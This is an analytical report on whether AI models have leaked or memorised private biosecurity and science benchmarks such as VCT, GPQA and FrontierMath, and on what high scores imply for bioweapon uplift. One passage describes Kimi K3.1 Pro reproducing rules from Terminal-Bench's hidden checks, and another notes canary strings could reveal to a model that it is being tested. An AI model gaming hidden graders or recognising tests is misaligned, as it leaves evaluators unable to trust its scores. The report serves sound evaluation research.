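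SecureBio reports only summary statistics, but a developer needs only an overall score to make this kind of selection. The test's owner could round scores to the nearest five points or limit the number of versions it tests before each release. A developer licensed to run the test in-house could ignore both restrictions, and outsiders would see only the score it chose to publish.

### What each safeguard leaves open

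Contracts are the main protection for questions sent to closed models. SecureBio forbids developers to train on any part of its tests. Anthropic's commercial terms treat a customer's prompts as confidential information, which Anthropic must destroy on request, except for backups and legally required copies. For Covered Models, Anthropic's right to retain data probably prevails over this duty, because the service-specific terms override the general ones when the two conflict.

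These contracts are hard to enforce. A test owner would rarely find out about a breach, and Anthropic limits most damages to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Forrester gives Fable 5's price as $10 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $50 per million of output. If each of the 3,220 requests in a ten-pass VCT run used 1,000 tokens of input and 5,000 of output, the run would cost about $840. For most claims, an evaluator that had bought nothing else could recover no more than that, while GPQA cost roughly $120,000 to make. The evaluator could still seek a court order to stop Anthropic from using the questions. Anthropic can also change its terms by posting the new version 30 days in advance, though not retroactively.

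SecureBio adds canary strings to its tests. A canary string is a unique piece of text that lets a developer find and remove a test file from its training data, and lets the owner search for copies online. It doesn't work if the evaluator's program sends a question without the string, because the copy in the developer's log then has no marker. Adding the string to every prompt would fix that, but it might also reveal to the model that it is being tested.

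SecureBio also keeps holdout sets that it shares with no outside organisation, and regularly tests models on them to look for leaks. World Class Biology may therefore have a held-out part beyond the 96 questions that Reflection received. But running a holdout set on a closed model sends the questions to the developer, so an evaluator that wants to keep a set off all outside APIs can use it only on models it runs itself.

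An owner could divide its holdout questions into portions and use each portion once per developer, but with small portions it could detect only large leaks. If a model would average 50% on both sets, chance alone could produce a gap of about 22 points between its scores on 25 fresh questions and 100 old ones.

A strict rule would count only a developer's first encounter with a question set. The developer's later models would need new questions, because the earlier run might have exposed the old ones. Each developer would then have one score that its own earlier API logs could not have inflated. Writing new questions would be expensive for a test like VCT, where more than 500 submissions yielded 322 questions, and changing them would remove the main advantage of a fixed test, that scores from different years are comparable. The owner would also need a record of every run by every licensee,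 since a licensee's test of a competitor's model would count as that competitor's first encounter. Even under this rule, a developer could still keep the questions.

An evaluator can download an open-weight model, disconnect the machine from the internet and run the test without anyone else seeing the questions. Sculley and colleagues describe a similar arrangement on Kaggle, where competitors submit models that run on a server without network access. To use this arrangement, developers of closed models would have to hand over their weights, which they guard closely.

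Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft Research India built TRUCE, a system for testing a model when neither the developer nor the test owner wants to show the other its data. One method uses a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a part of a computer's hardware that even the machine's operator cannot see into. The developer encrypts the model, the test owner encrypts the questions, and only the enclave can decrypt them. The enclave runs the test and releases the result. The other method, secure multi-party computation, lets the two sides' computers calculate the result together by exchanging encrypted messages, so neither side has to trust an enclave.

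On Llama2-7B, a small open model, Rajore and colleagues measured 0.0530 seconds per test item without protection, 0.0535 seconds in an enclave and 12.3 seconds with multi-party computation. Multi-party computation took more than 200 times as long as either alternative and moved about 199,000 gigabytes of data to process 5,153 items, or nearly 39 gigabytes each. It also requires both sides to know the model's architecture, which developers of closed models usually keep secret, and the version tested assumes that both sides follow the protocol. The leading models are far larger than Llama2-7B and may write thousands of words of reasoning before answering, so multi-party computation is impractical for them at these speeds and data volumes.

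Running a model in an enclave takes only about 1% longer, which makes an enclave the more realistic option for closed models. The test owner would have to trust the hardware's manufacturer and would need proof that the model in the enclave is the one the developer plans to release. Grading would also have to happen inside the enclave, since otherwise the replies and marking schemes would leave it. A developer might object that it could no longer see what the evaluator was asking. Anthropic introduced compulsory storage to detect people who seek help with dangerous biology, and that monitoring would not cover a sealed test of dangerous biology. The developer would have to agree in advance to an exception for evaluators it trusts.

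## What the evidence shows about leaks

Contracts govern how developers may use test questions but aren't evidence of how developers have used them. Outsiders rarely see training data, so they have to infer leaks from what a model writes and how it scores. Researchers have recently found models that can write out large parts of a published test. There is much less evidence about private questions.

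### Models that write out the test

In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for test questions in four base models that anyone can download. A base model is a language model that has learned to continue text but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. The researchers showed each model a few solved examples and then one question from a test. Evaluators normally stop a base model once it has answered, but the researchers let it keep writing and compared the extra text with the other questions in the same test.

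A base model prompted with test questions tends to produce more in the same style, so extra questions alone don't show that the test leaked. Qin and colleagues counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the complete question, every answer option and the text of the correct answer. They ignored differences in capitalization and spacing but accepted no paraphrases. None of the matching text was in the prompt, so a match is hard to explain unless the question was in the training data.

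ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 155 of the 448 questions (34.6%) in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced none. When only the question text had to match, ERNIE's share rose to 44.6%.

In an ordinary run, ERNIE answered 59.2% of GPQA correctly, while the other three models scored between 47.5% and 50.9%. When Qin and colleagues marked every question ERNIE had reproduced as wrong, its score fell to 32.8%. Leaving those questions out is fairer, because the model could presumably have answered some of them unaided. The two scores imply that ERNIE got 118 of the 155 reproduced questions right and 147 of the other 293, or 50%, which is about as good as its rivals. Its whole lead came from the questions it reproduced, though some of these may also have been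 easier.

ERNIE missed 37 questions even though it could write out their answers in another setting. A leak can therefore raise a score by less than you would expect from the number of leaked questions.

Some matches leave little doubt that a test leaked. ERNIE reproduced 96.3% of the programming problems in HumanEval along with their reference solutions, and copied a misspelling ("examble") from the original. Matches are weaker evidence when a test's questions resemble one another. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ by one word, so a model given one sentence can write the other without having seen it before. Each of the four models reproduced 13% to 14% of that test.

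### Why a model that reproduces nothing may still have seen the test

Qin and colleagues caution that finding no matches doesn't show that the training data contained no test questions. Their method finds only the questions that a model happens to write when prompted. For GPQA they ran each prompt once, with the model always choosing the most likely next word, so they would have missed anything it had memorized but did not produce in that run.

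The method probably works best on a model that trained on a copy of the test file, because each question can then prompt the model to produce the next. ERNIE produced several HumanEval problems in their original order. If a model had trained on a GPQA question only once, in a forum post surrounded by unrelated text, the preceding GPQA question would not prompt the model to produce it.

Strict matching can also miss exposure. HumanEval+ reuses HumanEval's problems but has its own reference solutions. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ problems, but it reproduced both the problem and the exact solution for only 6.1%. Strict matching would likewise miss a model that had learned an answer in different words, though that model would gain just as much on the test.

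Testing a base model also detects only material that entered in the first stage of training. Developers then train the model further on example answers and on tasks with rewards, and test material can enter then too. Qin and colleagues looked for this in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a finished model, by repeating an experiment by Schaeffer and Räuker. They used Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which an AI agent completes a task on a computer and a program hidden from the agent checks the result. They started the model's reasoning as though it were listing its instructions and let it continue. On 34 of 66 tasks, the list included rules that were not in the instructions but appeared to come from the hidden checks. The earlier Kimi K3 listed such rules on 6.

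In one of these tasks, the model had to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach. Kimi K3.1 Pro listed the four vocal ranges that the checking program used, although the task mentioned none. A musician might guess similar ranges, and an automatic judge counted the 34 cases, so some of them may be good guesses. The difference between the two versions is harder to explain by guessing. Terminal-Bench's checks are hidden from the agent, but anyone can download them, so this is still evidence about published material.

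SecureBio could adapt both methods to its private tests. It could show a downloadable base model a few questions from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and check whether the model produced others from the test. Running the model on its own machine would keep the questions private. For closed models, SecureBio could send only the opening of a scenario and check whether the model supplied the omitted details.

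### GPQA scores above 90%

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 96.0% for the new model on GPQA Diamond, the 198 hardest questions in GPQA. It lists five competing or earlier models at between 92.6% and 95.3%. Each figure is the model's best result at any reasoning effort, which slightly favours all of them. The highest and lowest scores differ by fewer than seven questions.

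Nobody outside OpenAI can work out how much of the 96% comes from ability rather than memory. A model would score 96% if it could answer 96% of the questions unaided and remembered none of the answers, if it could answer 90% unaided and remembered 60% of the answers, or if it could answer 50% unaided and remembered 92%. Telling these cases apart would require access to the training data or a new set of equally difficult questions.

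The last of the three is unlikely. Three base models that reproduced no complete GPQA question still scored about 50% on the full set, even before the training that teaches a model to reason at length. Astra should therefore score well above 50% without having seen the test. Choosing between 90% and 96% is much harder.

The seven Diamond questions that experts marked as unreliable offer a partial check for leaks. Where the key is wrong, a model that works out the right answer loses the point, so matching all seven doubtful keys would suggest that a model had seen the answers. Astra's score corresponds to about eight misses, which could include all seven. OpenAI could publish Astra's answers to those questions without revealing anything about its training data.

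### FrontierMath, where a developer had the answers

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, is the best-documented case of a developer holding a private test. OpenAI, which had paid for the problems, announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had scored about 25% on them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, most of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had believed that only Epoch AI would use their work.

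Epoch AI later described the arrangement in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had the statements and solutions to all but 50 of them. It would receive only the statements for those 50, so that Epoch AI could test models on problems whose solutions no developer had. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI wrote in a comment on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that there was a verbal agreement not to train on the material.

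The held-out set was not ready in time to check o3's result. Besiroglu's comment described a set "unseen-by-OpenAI" as though it already existed, but Epoch AI later said it was still finalising the 50 problems. Epoch AI and OpenAI do not appear to have since published separate o3 scores for the shared and held-out problems. Such scores would have revealed only a substantial leak. For a model that solves 25% of both sets unaided, chance alone could produce a gap of about 13 points between 250 shared problems and 50 held-out ones. A leak would have to give the model the solutions to more than a sixth of the shared problems to produce a larger gap.

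Some indirect evidence points against a large leak. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* quotes a post by Epoch AI's Elliot Glazer, who said that o3 had solved problems at all three difficulty levels but probably still struggled with the hardest. A model that had memorised solutions would be less likely to do worse on harder problems. However, Glazer was only saying what he expected, and the published 25% score was not broken down by difficulty.

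In January 2026, Epoch AI published separate results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro on problems that OpenAI had and problems held out from the company. On Tier 4, the hardest group, the model solved 5 of the 28 problems OpenAI had and 10 of the 20 held-out ones. If it had relied on memorised solutions, it would have done better on the problems OpenAI had, unless the held-out ones were much easier.

Following its June 2026 corrections, Epoch AI lists 43 problems in Tier 4 of FrontierMath, two of which are public. Epoch AI says that OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath. It cannot give the commissioned problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission, so Anthropic presumably had no copy of the solutions that OpenAI holds. OpenAI's Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, or 40 of the 41 private problems, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8%, or 36 of 41. Claude's score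 suggests that a strong model can solve most of Tier 4 without help from a leak.

A held-out set is of little use when scores are this high, because a model that solves nearly everything will score nearly the same on the held-out and shared questions, whether or not it has memorised the shared ones.

### What researchers have found about private biology tests

In the FrontierMath case, the developer received a copy under an agreement. Owners of private tests also worry about copies that developers receive through their APIs. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu and colleagues, 2024), which Sculley and colleagues cite on contamination, drew attention to this kind of exposure through commercial models.

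Later findings mostly concern material that anyone could download. Sculley and colleagues write that every major language model they tested had extensive, detailed knowledge of standard test datasets from the competition site Kaggle. Qin and colleagues' results also come from public tests. Neither paper documents a case where a private question in an API log ended up in a model.

Private test data have leaked from Kaggle competitions in more ordinary ways. In a contest to predict laboratory earthquakes, a few teams found and used a research paper that had already described and graphed the test data. In a contest to find artificial signals in radio telescope data, the organisers had processed the files in order of their correct labels without resetting the timestamps, so competitors could work out the answers from the file dates. Sculley and colleagues also mention owners who failed to keep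 old versions of their test sets private. An owner who guards only against leaks through the developer's API could miss mistakes like these.

Searches of the web and of research papers turn up no report of a leak from VCT or SecureBio's other question sets, and no published result of a check for one. SecureBio says it looks for leaks by testing models on questions it has never shared, but its April 2026 report on GPT-5.5 does not mention such a check. Chan and colleagues, in their 2026 review, list VCT among the existing tests and warn of contamination in general terms. The lack of reports could mean that SecureBio's checks found nothing and nobody wrote them up, or that a leak was too small to notice.

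The scores limit how much of VCT a model could have memorised. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%. If it could work out as many answers as the average virologist, who scored 22.1%, it would need to have memorised 38% of the test to score 52.0%. If it was at least as capable as OpenAI's o3, which scored 43.8%, it would need to have memorised no more than about 15%, or 47 questions. The second estimate assumes that o3 had not seen the questions.

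Other results suggest leaks are not the main reason for the high scores. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro beat every virologist before GPT-5.5 did, so leaks could explain both results only if two companies had trained on the test. GPT-5.5 also did well on SecureBio's other three written tests, which have different questions. A leak of VCT alone would not explain that, but a fault that let all of SecureBio's traffic into the training data could.

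The open-weight models provide better evidence. GLM-5.2 scored 56.4% on the text-only part of VCT's second version, and evaluators can run that model on their own machines without sending the questions to its developer through an API. A licensed copy of the questions could still have reached the training data.

### How large a leak must be before a test detects it

Comparing old questions with new ones is the most direct check on a private test, but small tests make it insensitive. Suppose an evaluator suspects that a model has memorised some of a test's 100 old questions and writes 100 new ones of equal difficulty. Suppose also that the model can answer half of either set unaided. The standard error of the difference between its two scores, which measures how much that difference varies by chance, is

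√(0.5 × 0.5/100 + 0.5 × 0.5/100) ≈ 7.1 points.

By the usual convention, the evaluator treats a gap as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or about 14 points. But a leak that truly raised the old score by 14 points would pass that bar only half the time, because chance would push the measured gap below it as often as above. For an 80% chance of detecting the leak, known as 80% power, the true gap has to be larger by another 0.84 standard errors:

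(1.96 + 0.84) × 7.1 ≈ 20 points.

Memorising a question raises a model's score only if the model would otherwise have got it wrong. A model that can answer half the questions unaided gains an average of half a point for each one it memorises, so a 20-point gap means it has memorised about 40 of the 100 old questions. If it had memorised 20, the gap would be about 10 points, and the evaluator would probably conclude that nothing had leaked.

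Writing more questions helps slowly. Halving the detectable gap takes four times as many.

| Questions in each set | Gap needed for 80% power | Share of old questions memorised |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 points | 40% |
| 400 | 10 points | 20% |
| 1,600 | 5 points | 10% |

VCT's first version had 322 questions. An evaluator who compared a model's scores on all of them with its scores on 100 new ones would need a gap of about 16 points to detect a leak, which corresponds to roughly 100 memorised questions. Writing 1,600 new questions would cost about $430,000 at GPQA's rate per question, and testing one closed model would expose them all to its developer.

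Repeating the same questions is a poor substitute for asking new ones. SecureBio ran each VCT question at least ten times on GPT-5.5 and reported a score of 52.0% ± 0.3 points. If that margin is the standard error over ten runs, the score varied by only about one point from run to run. It would have varied by 2.8 points if the model had an independent 52% chance of answering each question correctly on every run, so the model must have answered most questions consistently right or consistently wrong. More runs would measure its performance on those 322 questions more precisely but would not show whether the questions were unusually easy for it.

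Leaks also become harder to detect as models improve. With 100 questions in each set, if a model can answer 20% unaided, the evaluator has an 80% chance of noticing a leak when the model has memorised about a fifth of the old questions. If the model can answer 80% unaided, it would have to memorise about two-thirds of them for the evaluator to have the same chance. The best time to look for a leak is therefore early, while scores are low.

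All these figures depend on the two sets being equally difficult. Experts cannot guarantee that, so the evaluator needs a comparison model that is unlikely to have seen the old questions. If the comparison model scores 10 points lower on the new set, the new questions are probably harder, and only a larger drop in the suspected model's score suggests a leak.

In OpenAI's cyber tests, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that exposure to historical vulnerabilities might have affected the result, so it built a new version using vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on that version. The score of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%.

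Drops of 61 and 73 points are too large to be due to chance, but they do not show how much exposure had helped. The recent vulnerabilities may be harder to exploit, and OpenAI describes the new results as rates of arbitrary code execution (running any program on the target), which may be a stricter measure than the original score. Neither model is a clean comparison, since both may have seen the old vulnerabilities in training. The new version did reveal a difference between the models that the old one had obscured. GPT-5.6 Sol scored more than three-quarters as high as Astra on the old vulnerabilities but about a seventh as high on the recent ones.

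Virologists could also supply recent questions by describing experiments that failed within the past few months. A model that finished training before then could not have seen those particular cases. Cell cultures probably become harder to troubleshoot much more slowly than software becomes harder to attack, so a large drop in scores on the recent questions would be easier to attribute to a leak.

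## What a search-resistant question shows about uplift

Even if no question from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has ever leaked, a high score shows only that a model knows the answers. Whether those answers would help someone depends on what that person could have done without the model. For a single question, the uplift is

P(right answer with public sources and the model) − P(right answer with public sources alone).

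Search resistance is evidence of how likely someone is to answer a question correctly using public sources alone. If capable people with a web browser nearly always fail a question, a model that answers it correctly gives its user something they would be unlikely to find by searching. On VCT, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, while virologists with internet access averaged 22.1%. If non-experts with internet access would score no higher than the virologists, the model's advantage over a web search for non-experts is about 30 to 52 points.

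This inference assumes that the user's chance of success equals the model's score, but a user may not trust the model. Suppose the model is right with probability *m* and a web search with probability *w*. The user adopts the model's answer with probability *a*, whether or not it is right, and otherwise relies on the search. The uplift is then *a*(*m* − *w*). With *m* at 52%, *w* at 10% and *a* at 70%, it is 29 percentage points instead of 42. A user who could spot the model's mistakes would gain more. In 2025 SecureBio asked some of VCT's participants whether a model that matched them on such problems would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, but none was using a language model at work.

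The size of the gain also depends on the unit of measurement. VCT uses exact-match scoring, so one misjudged statement makes the whole answer wrong. If each question has seven independent statements, GPT-5.5's score corresponds to judging about 91% of statements correctly, against about 81% for the virologists. Its lead is then 10 points per statement, compared with 30 points per question. The gain in a laboratory is probably between the two, since someone who corrects the main fault and one irrelevant detail may still rescue the experiment.

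### Whose failure counts

Comparing a model with virologists shows whether it could stand in for a specialist colleague. Uplift is the difference between what one person can do with the model and without it. *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, 2026) also includes this comparison in its definition. The same answer helps a virologist and a physicist by different amounts because they start with different knowledge.

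Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, argue that evaluators should pay particular attention to people with little skill, because they are more likely than capable groups to attempt an attack, have more to gain from a model's help and can still do substantial harm. A state programme would ask about advanced techniques, whereas a small extremist group would ask basic questions about obtaining or producing an agent. VCT's questions suit someone between these extremes, who already works in a laboratory and has got stuck.

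*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, recommends that developers state which people they are worried about. Its sample text describes a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, and says it would be concerning if a model gave them PhD-level advice on laboratory techniques "in an accessible manner". VCT checks whether the advice is right but not whether a beginner could follow it.

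Time also matters, because a serious project could last far longer than the half-hour searches used to test GPQA's questions. The forum post *A call for a quantitative report card for AI bioterrorism* reports the sceptics' argument that a terrorist could eventually use Google Scholar to do anything a language model makes possible. It argues in reply that capability is better understood as a cost than as something people either have or lack.

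A simple calculation shows how uplift changes when people have more time. Suppose a problem takes an average of 20 hours to solve by searching the web and one hour by asking an AI model, and that each method has a constant chance of success per hour.

| Time available | Solved by web search | Solved with the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5% | 63% | 58 points |
| 10 hours | 39% | over 99% | 61 points |
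| 100 hours | 99% | over 99% | under 1 point |

With 100 hours, the uplift on this one problem almost disappears, although the model still saves 19 hours on average. But someone with five such problems and 50 hours in total would solve them all 11% of the time by searching and almost always with the model. The sceptics are therefore right about a patient person with one problem, but their argument is much weaker for someone with many problems and limited time, money or persistence.

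### Who writes the question

A virologist wrote each VCT scenario and knew which details to include. A beginner with the same failed experiment might leave out the one that matters, or fail to notice that anything had gone wrong. SecureBio accepts this objection "to some degree". It replies that tutorials, manuals and the AI models themselves can bring a beginner to the point where only an expert could help, which is where VCT begins. This is plausible, but VCT doesn't test whether beginners get that far.

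VCT also gives the model a list of possible statements, which nobody in a laboratory has. This matters little, since Ho and Berg point out that models did better on VCT when they wrote their own answers than when they had to select every correct statement from the list. But the scenario itself still contains a lot of expert judgement.

ABC-Bench, SecureBio's set of computer-based biology tasks, offers some evidence on that point. Liu and colleagues removed from its prompts any biological information that a non-expert could not readily find. An earlier version gave more hints about biology and method, which helped older models, but newer models did better without them. This evidence is limited, because writing code for a laboratory robot differs from diagnosing a sick cell culture, and experts still chose the task and specified the equipment. A closer test would give beginners the photograph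 and laboratory notes behind a VCT question and let them describe the problem to the model themselves. The fall in the model's score would show how much that score depends on the virologist's wording.

### Five problems in a row

Beam, Reflection AI's open-weight model, scored 52% on the text-only questions of VCT's second version, on which specialists scored 21%. Laboratory projects can fail at many points. If a project involved five independent problems like these questions, a solver with a 52% chance on each would solve all five 3.8% of the time (0.52⁵), and a solver with a 21% chance would do so 0.04% of the time.

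On one question, the better solver is 2.5 times as likely to succeed, and its success rate is 31 percentage points higher. It is 93 times as likely to get all five questions right, but the difference is then less than 4 points. Developers should therefore state whether they report uplift as a ratio or a difference. Anthropic's threshold for its trial of Claude Opus 4 was a ratio, five times the internet-only score. Ho and Berg think the difference is more natural. The difference matters more for estimating harm, because the number of extra successes is the number of attempts multiplied by the difference.

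The 3.8% depends heavily on the assumptions that the problems are independent and that the solver gets one try at each. The table shows how the figure changes when these assumptions change.

| Assumption | 52% solver clears all five | 21% solver clears all five | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent problems, one try each | 3.8% | 0.04% | 3.8 points |
| Independent problems, two tries each | 27% | 0.8% | 26 points |
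| Independent problems, three tries each | 56% | 3.3% | 52 points |
| Each solver clears all five or none | 52% | 21% | 31 points |

The last row describes a model that either knows a whole area of virology or doesn't. Real models are somewhere between that row and the first, because problems from one project draw on related knowledge. Ackerman and colleagues make a similar point about large sets of unconnected questions, where one underlying skill can determine the answers to ten or twenty. They also describe a model that gets only 25% of a test's tacit knowledge questions right, but whose correct answers together amount to fairly complete instructions for one task, so its score would understate the danger. VCT's overall score has the same limitation, because it doesn't show whether a model's correct answers cluster around one procedure.

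The rows with several tries are closer to laboratory work, where someone can report a failure and ask again. In ABC-Bench's laboratory experiment, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote programs for a robot that joins pieces of DNA. The first versions often contained errors, but the model fixed each one after seeing the error message. All three assemblies worked, a better success rate than the computer simulation had suggested. However, a failed cell culture gives less information than an error message, and GPT-5.5 tended to answer a given VCT question consistently right or consistently wrong. Asking it again without new information would help little, so the table overstates the benefit of the second and third tries.

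The table leaves out work that a written answer can't replace. If the project also needs skilled handwork that succeeds one time in ten, with or without the model, every number in the table falls by nine-tenths, including the differences. Ho and Berg report the sceptics' view that practical skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory are the real obstacles. They think the sceptics may overstate the importance of practical skill, because expert virologists don't seem to rank it well above other obstacles, and they note that quite a lot of people already have laboratory access. For someone who has both, the handwork lowers the chance of success only slightly, so the question score is a better guide to the outcome.

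### Answers that are public in pieces

SecureBio suggests that models learned virologists' knowledge from scattered papers, forums and patents. If so, everything in a model's answer to a search-resistant question might already have been on the web, but it is unclear whether that would make the answer "publicly available".

A question can resist searching even when every part of its answer is online. If an answer needs four facts from four places and a searcher has a 60% chance of finding each, the searcher finds all four only 13% of the time. That is close to the 12% success rate estimated earlier for GPQA's searchers. The searcher must also recognise that the facts belong together. On troubleshooting questions, the searcher often also has to judge which remedy most specialists would choose, since five forum posts may recommend five different ones.

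Ackerman and colleagues say that a model that accurately repeats what is on the open web is unlikely to change what anyone can do, but they count finding or combining that information far faster than a person could as a form of uplift. If only information that wasn't already public counted, models trained on public text could hardly ever provide uplift, however much they helped. A standard based on the time and effort needed to find and combine the information fits the formula better, because the formula concerns what a person would manage to do, which depends on whether they can find and combine the pieces.

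### What laws and company policies compare a model with

Lawmakers and developers have chosen different standards. *California SB 53* (2025) covers, among other catastrophic risks, the risk that a model gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a biological weapon. It excludes information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). The California Legislature's analysis of the bill lists this exemption among the amendments.

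On a plain reading, the reference to form in SB 53's exemption favours treating an assembled answer as new, because no public source gives it in that form. But the exemption covers accessible information and sets no limit on the effort needed to find it. A complete answer in an obscure forum thread would probably count as public even if every searcher had missed it. Search resistance is therefore useful evidence that an answer falls outside the exemption, but doesn't prove it.

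OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a risk to be "net new" before the company tracks its category closely. A risk is net new if nobody could currently bring about the outcome with existing tools and without frontier AI "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". A risk that depends on public information could therefore qualify if that information was hard or expensive to assemble. This criterion determines which kinds of risk OpenAI tracks, and a separate threshold applies to each model. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, it gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create known threats.

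Setting the baseline in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, keeps it from rising as AI improves. "Unlimited access" makes the comparison demanding, because it gives the novice far more than half an hour to search. The threshold is also about creating a threat, which is a whole project, while a question score covers at most one step of it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's document for complying with California's law and the EU's code of practice, comes closer to search-resistant questions. Its example for the middle tier of biological and chemical risk is detailed, accurate information, similar to talking with a specialist, that enables successful troubleshooting and that a non-specialist would struggle to find on the open internet or in manuals. This nearly describes VCT. But one example in the lowest tier is a model that "aggregates publicly available information within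 distinct domains", which is roughly how SecureBio explains the models' success on VCT. OpenAI could therefore place the same answer in either tier. The non-specialists' failure on VCT questions supports the middle tier, to the extent that the search test was sound.

Ho and Berg wrote in 2025 that Anthropic and Google DeepMind set thresholds much like OpenAI's, for meaningful help to people with few resources and a moderate scientific background. An internet-only baseline, like the one in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 trial, changes as the internet changes, and the internet now includes AI-written summaries of search results.

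The *Beam Model Technical Report* uses Kimi K3, another open-weight model, as the comparison in Reflection's 20-person trial of Beam. This suits Reflection's question of whether releasing Beam makes the world more dangerous than it already is. But Beam could provide no uplift over Kimi K3 and still provide a great deal over a search engine or the tools of 2021. Under SB 53, help from another foundation model would not count as a public source. Any claim that a model "provides no uplift" therefore needs to specify the baseline.

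### Tests whose answers are public

Some widely used tests, including ProtocolQA, provide little evidence about uplift because people could find the answers by searching. Anyone who looks up the original protocol can find the planted error almost every time by comparing the two texts, so *w* is close to 100% and the uplift is close to zero, even for a model with a perfect score. Ho and Berg raise this objection and also doubt that the planted errors resemble the ones people make. The test does measure a useful skill, noticing that a step is wrong. But comparing texts wouldn't help someone who followed the right protocol badly, because the error is in what they did.

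The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has a similar problem, because a searcher can often find the textbook-style facts it tests. Ho and Berg suggest that its questions may take this style because its makers designed it to support "unlearning", the removal of hazardous knowledge from a model. A broad sample of facts is useful for that purpose whether or not the facts are easy to find.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) notes that GPT-4 answered 60% to 75% of WMDP correctly, while earlier trials of several models found no significant gain over internet access alone. It takes this as a sign that test scores may not translate into real danger. The formula would predict this result for WMDP, because people without a model could look up much of the same material. The result is much weaker evidence against VCT, whose makers removed the questions that non-experts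 could answer by searching.

Public documentation doesn't always make a task easy. The programming guide and the protocol for ABC-Bench's robot task are public. Biologists who had a PhD or equivalent experience and knew the programming language had up to five hours and could use anything on the web except AI. They averaged 20%, with partial credit, while the eight models that Liu and colleagues tested scored between 51% and 100%. The biologists averaged 33% on designing DNA fragments, which is also well documented, while the models scored between 70% and 100%.

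The biologists' scores may be too low. Liu and colleagues suspect that presenting the tasks as programming problems put the biologists at a disadvantage, because they would normally design fragments with a dedicated tool. Even so, these results show why an evaluator can't infer *w* from whether a source exists and needs people to attempt the task. Liu and colleagues recommend precisely specified human baselines for such tests, because without them nobody can tell how much a new model adds to what people can already do. They also recommend that a test's tasks follow the steps of one pathway to harm, which would replace the five imaginary problems above with measured ones.

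### Screening prompts for uplift

Ackerman and colleagues, of Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group, tried to build both ideas into a set of questions using their Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework. They began with the activities involved in a bacterial attack, divided these into elements and then into tasks, listed what an attacker might ask to complete each task, and then wrote the prompts. Some tasks, such as keeping the project secret, have little to do with biology. They wanted prompts that draw out detailed, dangerous answers that traditional search tools can't supply.

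In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) collected more than 7,000 candidate prompts by generating them from the web, having people probe models and taking items from existing tests. They then removed duplicates, checked quality and assessed each prompt's "uplift diagnosticity", meaning whether it could reveal uplift, which left 1,010 prompts, about one in seven. The screening makes uplift an explicit condition for including a prompt, as SecureBio's search test did for VCT.

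The prompts have no answer key. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which 15 specialists rated 942 answers from an openly available model that the team did not name. They scored each answer for accuracy, completeness, novelty compared with existing knowledge and danger to the public. They also estimated how likely an ordinary user would be to accept the answer instead of looking elsewhere. That estimate is an attempt to measure *a*, which VCT leaves out, but it comes from specialists rather than users.

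In the framework, *w* can also change with the organism. Many tests, including Meta's, replace dangerous pathogens with safer relatives. Ackerman and colleagues object that the public record on a pathogen differs from the record on its safer relative. A tightly controlled bacterium generally has less published advice on laboratory work than a common laboratory species, but it may have more published about its history as a weapon. A search test on the safer relative could therefore overstate or understate what a searcher would find about the dangerous one.

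The same objection applies to their own pilot. The team had assessed each prompt's diagnosticity with one bacterium, but some of the pilot's prompts named a different one, chosen at random from three of the most dangerous. A prompt that search engines can't answer for one species may be easy for them to answer for another. Specialists rated the model's answers, but no one tried to answer the same prompts by web search, so the pilot provides no new measure of *w*.

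### How much a high score should change anyone's mind

The best argument for treating VCT scores as evidence of uplift is that a model could give someone working alone or in secret the advice that researchers usually get from colleagues. VCT's questions concern the points where virologists expect a person to fail without such advice. Non-experts couldn't find the answers online, and specialists with internet access got most of them wrong, so a model that gets half of them right gives this person help they couldn't get any other way. The test overrepresents hard problems, but help matters most there because a project tends to fail at its hardest points. Ho and Berg are generally sceptical of inferring uplift from written questions, but they think that beating experts on VCT lends special credibility to the claim that models could help amateurs.

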